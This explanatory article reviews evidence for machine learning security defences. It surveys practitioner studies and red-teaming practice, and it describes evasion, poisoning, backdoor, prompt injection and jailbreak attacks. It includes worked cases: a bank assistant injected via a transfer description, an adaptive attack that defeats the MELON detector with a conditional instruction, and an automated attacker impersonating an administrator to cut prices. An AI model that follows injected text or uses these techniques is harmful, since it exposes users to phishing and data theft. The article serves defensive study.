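# Defences that practitioners recommend for machine learning systems, and the evidence for them

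## Attacks on machine learning systems and how a defence is tested

A developer builds a machine learning system by collecting examples and running an algorithm that finds a pattern in them, instead of writing out rules. Banks, shops and governments use such systems to filter email, check identities and answer customers, which gives people reasons to attack the systems. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them.

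Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals in security and machine learning how to protect machine learning systems. Their answers fell into five groups: hire people to attack the system, train the engineers, use several models instead of one, clean the training data, and keep up ordinary security. These measures help more against some attacks than others, and the quality of the evidence for them depends on how they were tested.

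### The main kinds of attack

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. After training, the developer uses the model on new inputs, and the parameters usually stay fixed until somebody retrains it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

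An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training data to change what the model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, so that their later messages would get through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the first such attack (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one the researchers had chosen. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch.

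Some attackers query a model to extract information. They may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Others collect enough of the model's answers to build a copy that performs about as well as the original. Researchers first did this to several online prediction services.

Language models have added two more problems, prompt injection and jailbreaks. They receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model reads, to make it act against its user or operator. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), whose firm sells protection against such attacks, describe a test of an online bank's assistant in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial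 AI assistant*. The firm sent a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the description field. When the recipient asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and became a channel for phishing. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something that the developer has forbidden. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt requesting ways to make dangerous materials, supposedly as research for a spy thriller.

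### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant reads customers' messages, looks up orders in a database, writes replies, and passes suspicious-looking refund claims to staff. Every month the retailer retrains it on past chats. Kakkad and colleagues built a similar chatbot for a student exercise. It took orders for a bakery and learned from its conversations. Students had to send it messages until it mistook the bakery's best-selling cookie for another product, so that customers could no longer order the cookie.

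The recommendation to use several models instead of one can refer to an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one decision, or to a screening model, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Data vetting, another recommended measure, covers all checks on data before training: filtering, redaction of personal details, and checks of where the data came from.

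| Point in the system | What an attacker can do there | Measure that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Reword a false refund claim until the assistant stops flagging it (evasion); talk the assistant into forbidden content (jailbreak); give it orders against the retailer (prompt injection) | Screening model on inputs; ensemble that judges refund claims |
| Text in the order database, such as gift notes | Leave instructions that the assistant reads later while serving someone else (prompt injection) | Screening of retrieved text; ordinary security, such as a database login that reaches only the current customer's orders |
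| Assistant's reply | Extract personal details that the model has memorised; collect replies to train a copy (theft) | Screening model on outputs; redaction before training; limits on the number of queries |
| Stored chats | Plant conversations that teach wrong answers or a secret trigger (poisoning, backdoor) | Data vetting before each retraining |
| Servers and staff accounts | Break in and take the model or the database | Ordinary security, such as access control and encryption |

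The other two measures, red teaming and training, do not fit in a single row of the table. A red team is a group of people, or programs they direct, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It can try all of these routes and combine them. Training is for the engineers who decide, months before any attack, whether the assistant gets a database login and how much access that login gives.

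Real support systems have had flaws at the same points. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported flaws in Salesforce's AI agents that let attackers get at customer records by prompt injection and smuggle them out inside DNS requests, the lookups that turn web names into addresses. Features that look harmless can also be exploited. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of these bots would email a customer the transcript of a chat, and De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address to make them send phishing messages from the company's own mailbox.

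### Measuring an attack and the cost of stopping it

A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. The retailer's might be "a customer with an ordinary account who wants other people's addresses, can send any number of messages, and sees only the replies". Researchers call this kind of limited access black-box access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate an attack instead of finding one by trial and error.

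The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attack. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks, including running a harmful script and emailing away the user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25 attempts.

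If each attack attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, do not fit this formula. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against a version that operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. At that rate, the formula would give 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. Presumably attacks always fail in some situations and succeed early in others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a success rate applies only to the model and setting tested and doesn't carry over to a different setting, such as a retailer's chat window.

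Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

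Defences also interfere with legitimate use. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. Because most traffic is harmless, even a low rate can affect many legitimate users. If the retailer gets 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 100 messages from honest customers daily to stop at most ten attacks. A defence can also make a system less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, one defence cut the usefulness score of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%.

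### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. The two can give very different results for the same system. When CAISI first tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and British colleagues then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81%.

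For example, suppose the engineers of the retailer's assistant add a filter trained on a public collection of prompt injections, most of which tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. The filter blocks the whole collection, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. An attacker who knows about the filter, or who notices which messages get through, can drop that wording and write that under a new store policy every order query must also list the previous customer's address, which doesn't resemble any of the filter's training examples.

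Attackers can automate this trial and error. In one method that Nasr and colleagues describe, a language model writes variations on an attack, a program runs each against the defended system and scores how close it came to succeeding, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Knowing the defence's design makes the search easier. They also attacked MELON, which runs an agent once on the user's real request and once on a dummy request to summarise whatever the agent retrieved. If the agent takes the same actions both times, those actions must come from instructions hidden in the retrieved text, and MELON raises an alarm. An attack designed without knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the design, the search soon found a conditional instruction that told the agent to disregard the malicious part if it was only summarising. The second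 run then didn't include the malicious actions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Security researchers assume that attackers know how a defence works, a convention that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A retailer's attackers may not have read the paper behind its defence, but designs leak, and patient attackers can infer a good deal from what gets blocked. The assumption gives a worst case, and many real attackers put in less effort. Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, acknowledge that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

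The gap between static and adaptive test results varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones; on another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *AutoDojo* found that adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate too high to ignore against most of the defences that had suppressed the static attack. Against some weak defences, however, its attacks did worse than the static one because its rules barred it from reusing known attacks. Static lists of attacks may no longer measure much on current models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with requests drawn from 7,826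 harmful aims and found that fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked any more. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were revised step by step.

Some defences withstand adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against a program that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each reply before it was sent.

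### Five kinds of evidence

Cryptographers can prove, under stated assumptions, that some of their methods are secure. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so the case for a defence rests on observation. The retailer wants to know whether a measure will reduce harm in a working business, and some kinds of observation come closer to answering that than others. The ranking below is rough, and a careful test low on the list can be worth more than a sloppy one above it.

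Practitioners' opinion is the weakest evidence for a defence. It can show which defences people consider practical and which problems they run into, and an experienced engineer may well be right. But the 12 people in the survey by Kakkad and colleagues made recommendations without measuring any effect, and a defence can be popular because it is familiar.

Static tests provide some evidence, take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. A defence that fails against known attacks is certainly inadequate, but passing shows only that it stops the attacks tested. Even that result may not hold in other settings. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs the same defences on several benchmarks, found that defences effective on one often failed on others.

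Tests with adaptive attackers are more realistic. They can show how to break a defence, but they can't prove that it holds, because a better attacker may appear later. Nasr and colleagues' standard is that a defence passes only if evaluators try as hard as possible to break it and fail. The value of a pass therefore depends on the skill, time and computing power that went into the attack. Laboratory tests also don't show whether the retailer's staff would install the defence properly or switch it off after complaints.

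A field trial with a comparison group can detect the effect of a training course for engineers. A retailer might train half of its engineering teams, chosen at random, and later compare the flaws that testers find in both halves' work. Without the untrained half, nobody could tell the effect of the course from that of a new model or a quiet year. Attacks themselves may be too rare to compare. If one retailer in 50 suffers a noticed attack each year, a one-year trial of a measure that halves the risk, with 100 retailers on each side, would produce on average one incident against two, and chance could easily create that difference. Trials therefore tend to count something more frequent, such as mistakes in a simulated attack, but researchers still have to show that fewer mistakes mean fewer break-ins.

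Records of real incidents rank highest because the attackers, the systems and the losses are all real. They also show where laboratory research is wrong about what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector had difficulty classifying and identified 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and none of the calculated alterations common in the research literature.

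Incident records omit much of the information needed to judge a particular defence. They rarely show how many similar systems withstood the same attack, so they give no success rate. They also miss attacks that nobody noticed. There may be many of these, because detecting that a model is under attack remains an unsolved problem and many companies don't look. None of the 21 practitioners interviewed for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reported monitoring their models for attacks. An incident database would not list the slow poisoning of the retailer's AI assistant over half a year if staff blamed the worsening answers on a bad retraining run.

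## What practitioners recommend and why companies adopt little of it

The five recommendations come from an online questionnaire. Kakkad and colleagues, three of the four at Carnegie Mellon University, advertised it on posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and on a message board for the university's students and alumni. Of the 24 people who got in touch, the researchers chose 12 who worked in machine learning or security and paid each $5 for about ten minutes. The paper came out in February 2026, but recruiting began in 2023, before most companies let language models read email or query databases.

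The 12 had less experience of machine learning than of security. None had worked in machine learning for five years, and seven had about a year's experience or none. Four had at least five years in security. Five of the 12 had come across a security flaw in a machine learning project.

### What the 12 said

The researchers asked participants two free-text questions about how companies could protect their models from attack and keep the data private. One participant (B5) wanted companies to hire attackers to break the system or use it in unintended ways. B4 preferred purple teaming, in which attackers and the company's own security staff work together. Various participants wanted technical training for machine learning engineers, but the paper gives no number or quotation.

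B4 also suggested layers of different models, so that there would be no single point of failure. The two other answers that Kakkad and colleagues put under the same heading concern a single model. B7 wanted software that checks a model's layers for threats, and B11 wanted to protect the model's parameters, so only B4 recommended using several models.

B8 and B9 wanted companies to filter training data, especially for chatbots, and suggestions for filtering included removing personal details. Another participant asked for more trial runs before release. B1 and B12 thought that basic security hygiene would prevent attacks, and B10 stressed encryption as a protection against tampering. Encryption can keep an intruder from reading the retailer's stored chats, but it doesn't stop a customer from planting false information by chatting with the assistant.

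In their conclusions, Kakkad and colleagues add a sixth measure, adversarial training, in which developers include attack examples in the training data so the model learns to handle them. They write that participants emphasised it, but it appears in none of the answers they report.

About two thirds of the participants, presumably eight people, thought that security measures would affect a model's accuracy most. The rest split evenly between the time a model takes and its overall performance. Kakkad and colleagues treat accuracy as what companies most fear losing, but the printed question mentions only the "impact" of a security policy, so some participants may have expected security to protect accuracy.

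Among non-technical factors, participants rated ethics highest, then convenience, then money. Money may have come last because survey respondents don't have to pay for anything. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed about their actual projects talked a good deal about budgets and deadlines.

### An "expertise effect" that the data don't support

Kakkad and colleagues report one statistical result, which they use to argue for more security education. They tested whether concern about attacks was associated with six kinds of background (work experience and education in each of security, machine learning and privacy). The association was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for three of the six: security experience, security education and privacy education. They call this an "expertise effect".

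The first problem is that they did not measure concern. They identify the item for concern as question 13, which the appendix prints as a statement that machine learning is essential in today's computing. The number is probably a slip, since the answer options in the results tables belong to question 10, which asks how relevant security is to machine learning. But a person can find security highly relevant without being worried about it.

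Kakkad and colleagues also calculated their p-values incorrectly. They used Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples. It keeps the totals in a table of counts fixed and calculates how probable each possible table would be if the two characteristics were unrelated. The p-value is the probability of the observed table plus the probabilities of all other tables that are no more likely. They calculated only the probability of the observed table, which is usually much smaller than the p-value.

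For education in privacy, the reported p-value is 0.001. Four of the 12 participants called security extremely relevant, seven called it moderately relevant and one chose a weaker option. Of the five with a privacy education, one called it extremely relevant, three called it moderately relevant and one chose the weaker option. There are 792 ways to pick five people out of 12, and 4 × 35 × 1 = 140 of them produce this split, so the probability of the observed table is 140/792, or 0.177. Adding the probabilities of all other tables that are no more likely gives 582/792, a p-value of 0.73.

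The counts in the appendix give the following values for the six tests:

| Background | Printed value | Probability of the observed table | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Experience in machine learning | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.0 |
| Experience in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
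| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the correct p-values is below 0.05. Even if the printed values were correct, they would need a stricter threshold, because six tests give six chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by six, giving about 0.008, and the only printed value below that is the mistaken 0.001.

One of the seven participants with a security education called security extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without one. With so few people this difference means little, but it doesn't show that security education makes people more concerned. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to generalise from and leans towards people connected with Carnegie Mellon. Their list of recommendations is still useful as a record of what these 12 people thought of.

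### Which recommendations recur in larger studies

Ordinary security measures have the broadest support. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and had them draw their systems and the places where an attacker might get in. The 13 who mentioned any defence all named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption, but only eight named one specific to machine learning.

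A larger survey had similar results. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. The practitioners mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. The researchers asked this before describing any attacks, so the answers reflect concerns the practitioners already had.

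Some companies also check their data, though often for reasons other than security. Five of the start-up employees had people reviewing data or results, but only two of the five knew that this also makes an attack harder. In the survey of 139 participants, five dismissed poisoning as a threat because somebody checked their training data. Such checks may catch broken or mislabelled records, but they may not catch records that an attacker has made to look normal.

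Other studies support the wish for training. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, though at small ones the two could be the same person. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) also reports low awareness among practitioners. Its sample had 83 participants according to Grosse and colleagues and 72 according to Kakkad and colleagues.

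More recently, practitioners have asked for quicker help than a course. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), they tried three methods of working out who might attack a system built on generative AI, and how, and asked for short training sessions, templates and checklists. They gave the highest ratings to a method with software support and a ready-made catalogue of threats, and said it took relatively little effort. The ratings measure how helpful each method felt and don't show that the resulting systems were harder to attack.

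Fewer practitioners recommend hiring people to attack a company's own systems, known as red teaming. Apart from B5 and B4, the clearest recommendation is from Kumar and colleagues themselves, who worked at Microsoft and listed red teaming among the things that machine learning security lacked. In 2020 they named Facebook as the first company with a red team for AI. Large AI developers have since set up their own.

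These studies offer no comparable support for B4's idea of combining models. Some of the start-up employees ran several models in sequence, but each did a different job. Such a chain passes one model's mistake on to the next, whereas the other models in an ensemble can outvote it.

People who don't mention a measure may still think it is a good one. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study about privacy with AI developers in Europe, allowed for this by first asking the developers which protective measures they knew and then showing them a list of 18 with short definitions. Kakkad and colleagues asked only the open question, so the answers they received favour measures that people already have in mind.

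### How little companies do

Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations whether they secured their machine learning systems. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, three did. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten of the 28 were cybersecurity organisations, so the average company was probably doing less.

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had any defence in place against attacks on machine learning, and nearly half had never heard of such attacks.

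The survey of 139 practitioners doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though participants reported on average about three of seven possible security measures. The list included documentation, guidelines and plans for failures, so a company could report three measures without having done anything that would stop an attacker.

Grosse and colleagues found that the number of measures a company took rose with its past exposure to attacks, the expected risk of another attack and the time it had been running models. Company size made no detectable difference. Participants who said they had studied attacks on machine learning reported 3.5 measures on average, against 2.7 for the others. The strength of this last finding is unclear because the main text gives a p-value of 0.0024 and the appendix gives 0.05.

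Even if the difference is real, it may not mean that education leads to more defences. Companies that worry about attacks may hire people who have studied them, or send their staff on courses. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

All of these figures come from 2023 or earlier. Many of the companies used machine learning for forecasts or image recognition, which have different problems from a support assistant that talks to strangers.

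### Companies with little to defend

Some companies have good reason to do little because attackers can't reach their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see or change (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Another third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the answers, as the retailer does with its assistant, but gave them no access to the model or training data.

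Participants in the earlier survey often gave this kind of reason. Fourteen considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders couldn't access their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. About 17% (24 people) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five of them described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two poisoning. In two of the evasion cases, both involving autonomous vehicles, the participants doubted that anybody had acted on purpose.

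Even companies that keep outsiders out of their systems may use outside data and models. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 71.6% said that outsiders couldn't access their training data. Yet at least four in ten of this group took some of that data from public sources, where an attacker might alter it before the company collects it. Of all participants, 48.1% took somebody else's model and trained it further on their own data. Such a model can contain a backdoor planted by its original developer or by someone who attacked that developer.

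The same survey gives reason to doubt that some academic attacks apply in practice. Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can change 10% to 30% of the training data. Participants seldom reported using that share of public data, and tended to use either much more or none. A company may therefore be right to conclude that an attack in a research paper doesn't apply to it, but to know this it has to check where its data and models come from.

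### What gets in the way

Mink and colleagues studied why practitioners leave their models undefended. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, paid $89 for a 90-minute interview, and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. The sample was young and mostly male, and freelancers may differ from permanent staff. Interviews like these can show which obstacles exist, but not how common each one is.

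One obstacle is that engineers are rarely required to learn about attacks. The interviewees' field produces more research than anyone can read, so they learned what a project, a degree or an employer required, which almost never included attacks on machine learning. Several had taken security courses at work, but these dealt with passwords and phishing. None had come across attacks on machine learning in an online course. Some had learned about them by chance from podcasts or social media, where they heard more about attacks than about defences.

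University courses helped only a little. Three interviewees had encountered the subject in a course, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), citing earlier research, identifies the lack of university training as a major reason why even practitioners who know about the risks struggle to evaluate the security of their own models.

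Interviewees also had trouble judging their own risk. One, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would need to break into its internal systems to craft a misleading input. In fact, an attacker can do this by sending queries and watching the answers. Another, who worked in banking, relied on the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models. That team may well keep intruders out, but clients had legitimate access to the models and could use it to extract data.

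Almost none of the interviewees tested their models against attacks. They measured accuracy, and some tried unusual inputs such as negative numbers or very long sentences. One promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model, which resembles amateur red teaming. But people who try random inputs are unlikely to find the ones an attacker would calculate.

It can also be unclear whose job defence is. Data engineers often didn't know what their data would be used for, and data scientists didn't know how others had collected or cleaned it. This is a particular problem with poisoning, because the attack enters with the data but the damage appears only once the model is in use. At the retailer, the people who store the chats, the people who retrain the assistant and the people who answer complaints might each see part of the attack without recognising it.

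Security teams were often just as uninvolved. The interviewee in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security staff. Others said the security programmer, the web developers or the owner of the company should protect the models. Only one interviewee, who worked on military intelligence, had a dedicated team for attacks on machine learning.

In other studies, too, practitioners left the problem to somebody else. Four of the 15 start-up employees whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed said clients or other teams were responsible. Some of the organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study expected their machine learning service provider to handle it, and many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries were already safe against such attacks.

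Even a team that accepts the job of defending its models needs time and money. The interviewee from military intelligence estimated that an adequate defence takes three or four specialists, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. Others said their deadlines left no time for this work. Some would give up a little accuracy to avert a serious threat, but a macroeconomic forecaster thought banks never would, because less accurate predictions cost them money.

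Many interviewees would have used a defence if it had come with the software they already had, but none knew of such a tool. Research papers didn't provide a substitute, because practitioners found them hard to understand and their results hard to reproduce.

These obstacles affect the five recommendations differently. A small retailer can't easily afford to hire professional attackers, and its engineers may not find a suitable course. Vetting the chats before retraining mainly requires two teams to talk to each other. Ordinary security is the easiest to start with because somebody is usually already responsible for it, but it can leave people feeling safer than they are.

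### What laws and official guidance ask for

Several of the recommendations now appear in laws and official guidance. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers most of them. Article 4 requires companies that develop or use AI systems to make sure their staff know enough about AI. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and calls for measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidential data where appropriate. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to secure both the model and the computers it runs on.

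The retailer would have to comply with Article 4, but its support assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and relaxing Article 4, so companies should check the version in force.

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance. Its code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, recommends that organisations train their staff, test their systems, control access and track where data and models come from. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code later that year. In the United States, NIST's guidance on generative AI, also voluntary, suggests red teaming and checking where training data comes from.

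Using several models has the least official backing. Article 15 mentions redundancy, such as backup systems, to keep a system working when something fails. A backup helps if the first model crashes, but an attacker who can fool one model may also be able to fool a similar one.

None of this is evidence that the measures work. Officials write such rules largely on the advice of experts, so a company that cites both the experts and the law may be counting the same opinion twice. But a legal duty can change what companies do. One person Mink and colleagues interviewed obtained security certificates mainly to convince big clients, and others took courses because their employers required them. More of them might have learned about attacks on machine learning if those courses had covered the subject.

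## How expert red teams work and what they find

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, about five years before participant B5 told Kakkad and colleagues that companies should hire attackers. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Some were models on their own, and others were applications that used a model, such as assistants and plugins.

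The team describes each finding under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness those techniques exploit, and the impact. The table applies these headings to one of Microsoft's cases and to a hypothetical finding at the retailer with the support assistant.

| Element | Microsoft's test of a video application | Possible test of the retailer's assistant |
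|---|---|---|
| System | An application that processes uploaded videos with generative AI | The website chat, the model and the order database |
| Actor | A malicious user | A customer with an ordinary account |
| Techniques | Scan the services behind the application, then upload a specially made video file | Order a gift for another customer, put instructions in the gift note, and wait for the recipient to ask about the parcel |
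| Weakness | An outdated video component that would send requests to internal systems | The model follows instructions in text it retrieves, and nothing checks the links in its replies |
| Impact | Access to internal resources and higher privileges | The recipient gets a phishing link in the retailer's own chat window |

The weakness in the video application had nothing to do with AI. A team that tested only the model would have missed it.

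### Planning an engagement

The red team and the owner first agree on what the testers may touch. The retailer might offer a copy of its assistant filled with invented customers, a few test accounts, and a phone number to call if the testers come across a real intruder. A copy protects customers, but it can differ from the live system in ways that matter, so some teams use both. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker rehearsed on a simulation of an AI-run vending business in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It posed as a trusted administrator to get the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50. It also got the business to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and it cancelled another customer's order.

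An AI agent being tested might also escape the test environment and do damage elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, which tests models for the large AI developers, attacks its own test environments to see whether anything can escape, and monitors what the agents do in them.

The team next defines the threat model. For the retailer, the actors include a customer who sees only the assistant's replies and anyone who can get text into the order database. Microsoft's testers also play users who mean no harm. In one operation, they acted as people in distress to see how a chatbot answered. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries without mentioning gender, made 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when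 an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone uses a deliberate jailbreak to get it.

The testers then choose which harms to try to cause. Microsoft's team starts with a harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because a team that starts from a list of known attacks may demonstrate ones that don't matter to the business. The retailer might care most about leaked addresses and fraudulent refunds, and much less about someone getting the assistant to write a rude poem.

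The model's abilities also limit which attacks are worth testing. Large models can often read base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to disguise a request. A small model may not understand the encoding, and testing it this way would waste time. Some useful abilities also create risks. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones followed users' instructions better, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

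### From the attack to the report

Red teams usually try simple methods first. Calculating an attack from the model's parameters takes a lot of computing power and requires white-box access, which most commercial systems don't give. Microsoft's testers found that cruder methods often worked as well or better. One model that accepts images usually refused illegal requests when they typed them, but often complied when they wrote the same requests on a picture.

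The more serious findings tend to combine several steps. In one operation, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to find out which internal functions an application had. They then planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Each step might have looked minor if tested separately.

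Microsoft's free tool PyRIT helps red teams test more prompts by producing variations of a prompt, sending them to the target and scoring the replies. Its scoring works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but the team had to ask specialists about medicine or weapons. The team also needs people who know other languages and cultures. In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts.

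Good records matter more in red teaming than in ordinary software testing, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Testers need to save the exact input, the model version, its settings and the full reply, then repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds. When Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), many did not work reliably even on the model where they had first succeeded.

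Automatic scoring needs checking. Nasr and colleagues had human judges settle appeals in their contest because the software sometimes scored attacks wrongly. One of their automated attackers learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence.

The report should let an engineer reproduce each attack and judge how urgent the fix is. An entry for the retailer might read: "A customer with an ordinary account can make the assistant send a phishing link to the recipient of a gift. The attack succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts." At Microsoft, the red team's job ends with the report, and the product teams design the fixes. In the video case, they updated the faulty component and cut it off from the network.

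A benchmark, by contrast, gives a score on a fixed set of questions. That is useful for comparing models before buying one, but the retailer's engineers couldn't learn from a score of 94% that gift notes were the problem.

### Purple teaming

In a conventional exercise, the defenders, or blue team, get the report at the end. In purple teaming, which participant B4 preferred, the red and blue teams work together. At the retailer, the testers would plant a gift note while the security staff watched the logs for any sign of it. The engineers might then block unknown links in replies, and the testers would try to bypass that defence the same afternoon.

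Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continual rounds of attack and repair may make attacks more expensive than a single round of red teaming does, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. But the defenders know an attack is coming, so a retailer that wants to find out whether its staff would notice a real one needs at least one exercise that they haven't heard about.

Researchers also use "red teaming" for an automated process in which a program generates attacks and the developer trains the model to resist those that work. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two attack programs against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after retraining, attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult test tasks,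 compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. He, Wang and colleagues think the program that found more attacks had kept rewording a few tricks. The eight-task gap could be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. For anyone who pays for red teaming, the number of distinct weaknesses found is a better measure than the number of successful prompts.

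### What tests with known attacks miss

In the US agent-hijacking test, a skilled red team wrote new attacks that raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, workplace chat and banking tasks. Each hijacking scenario it counted paired a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data that the agent reads. The red team wrote its attacks for the office tasks, but they also succeeded in the other three settings. An attacker may therefore have a good chance against the retailer's system without knowing much about it.

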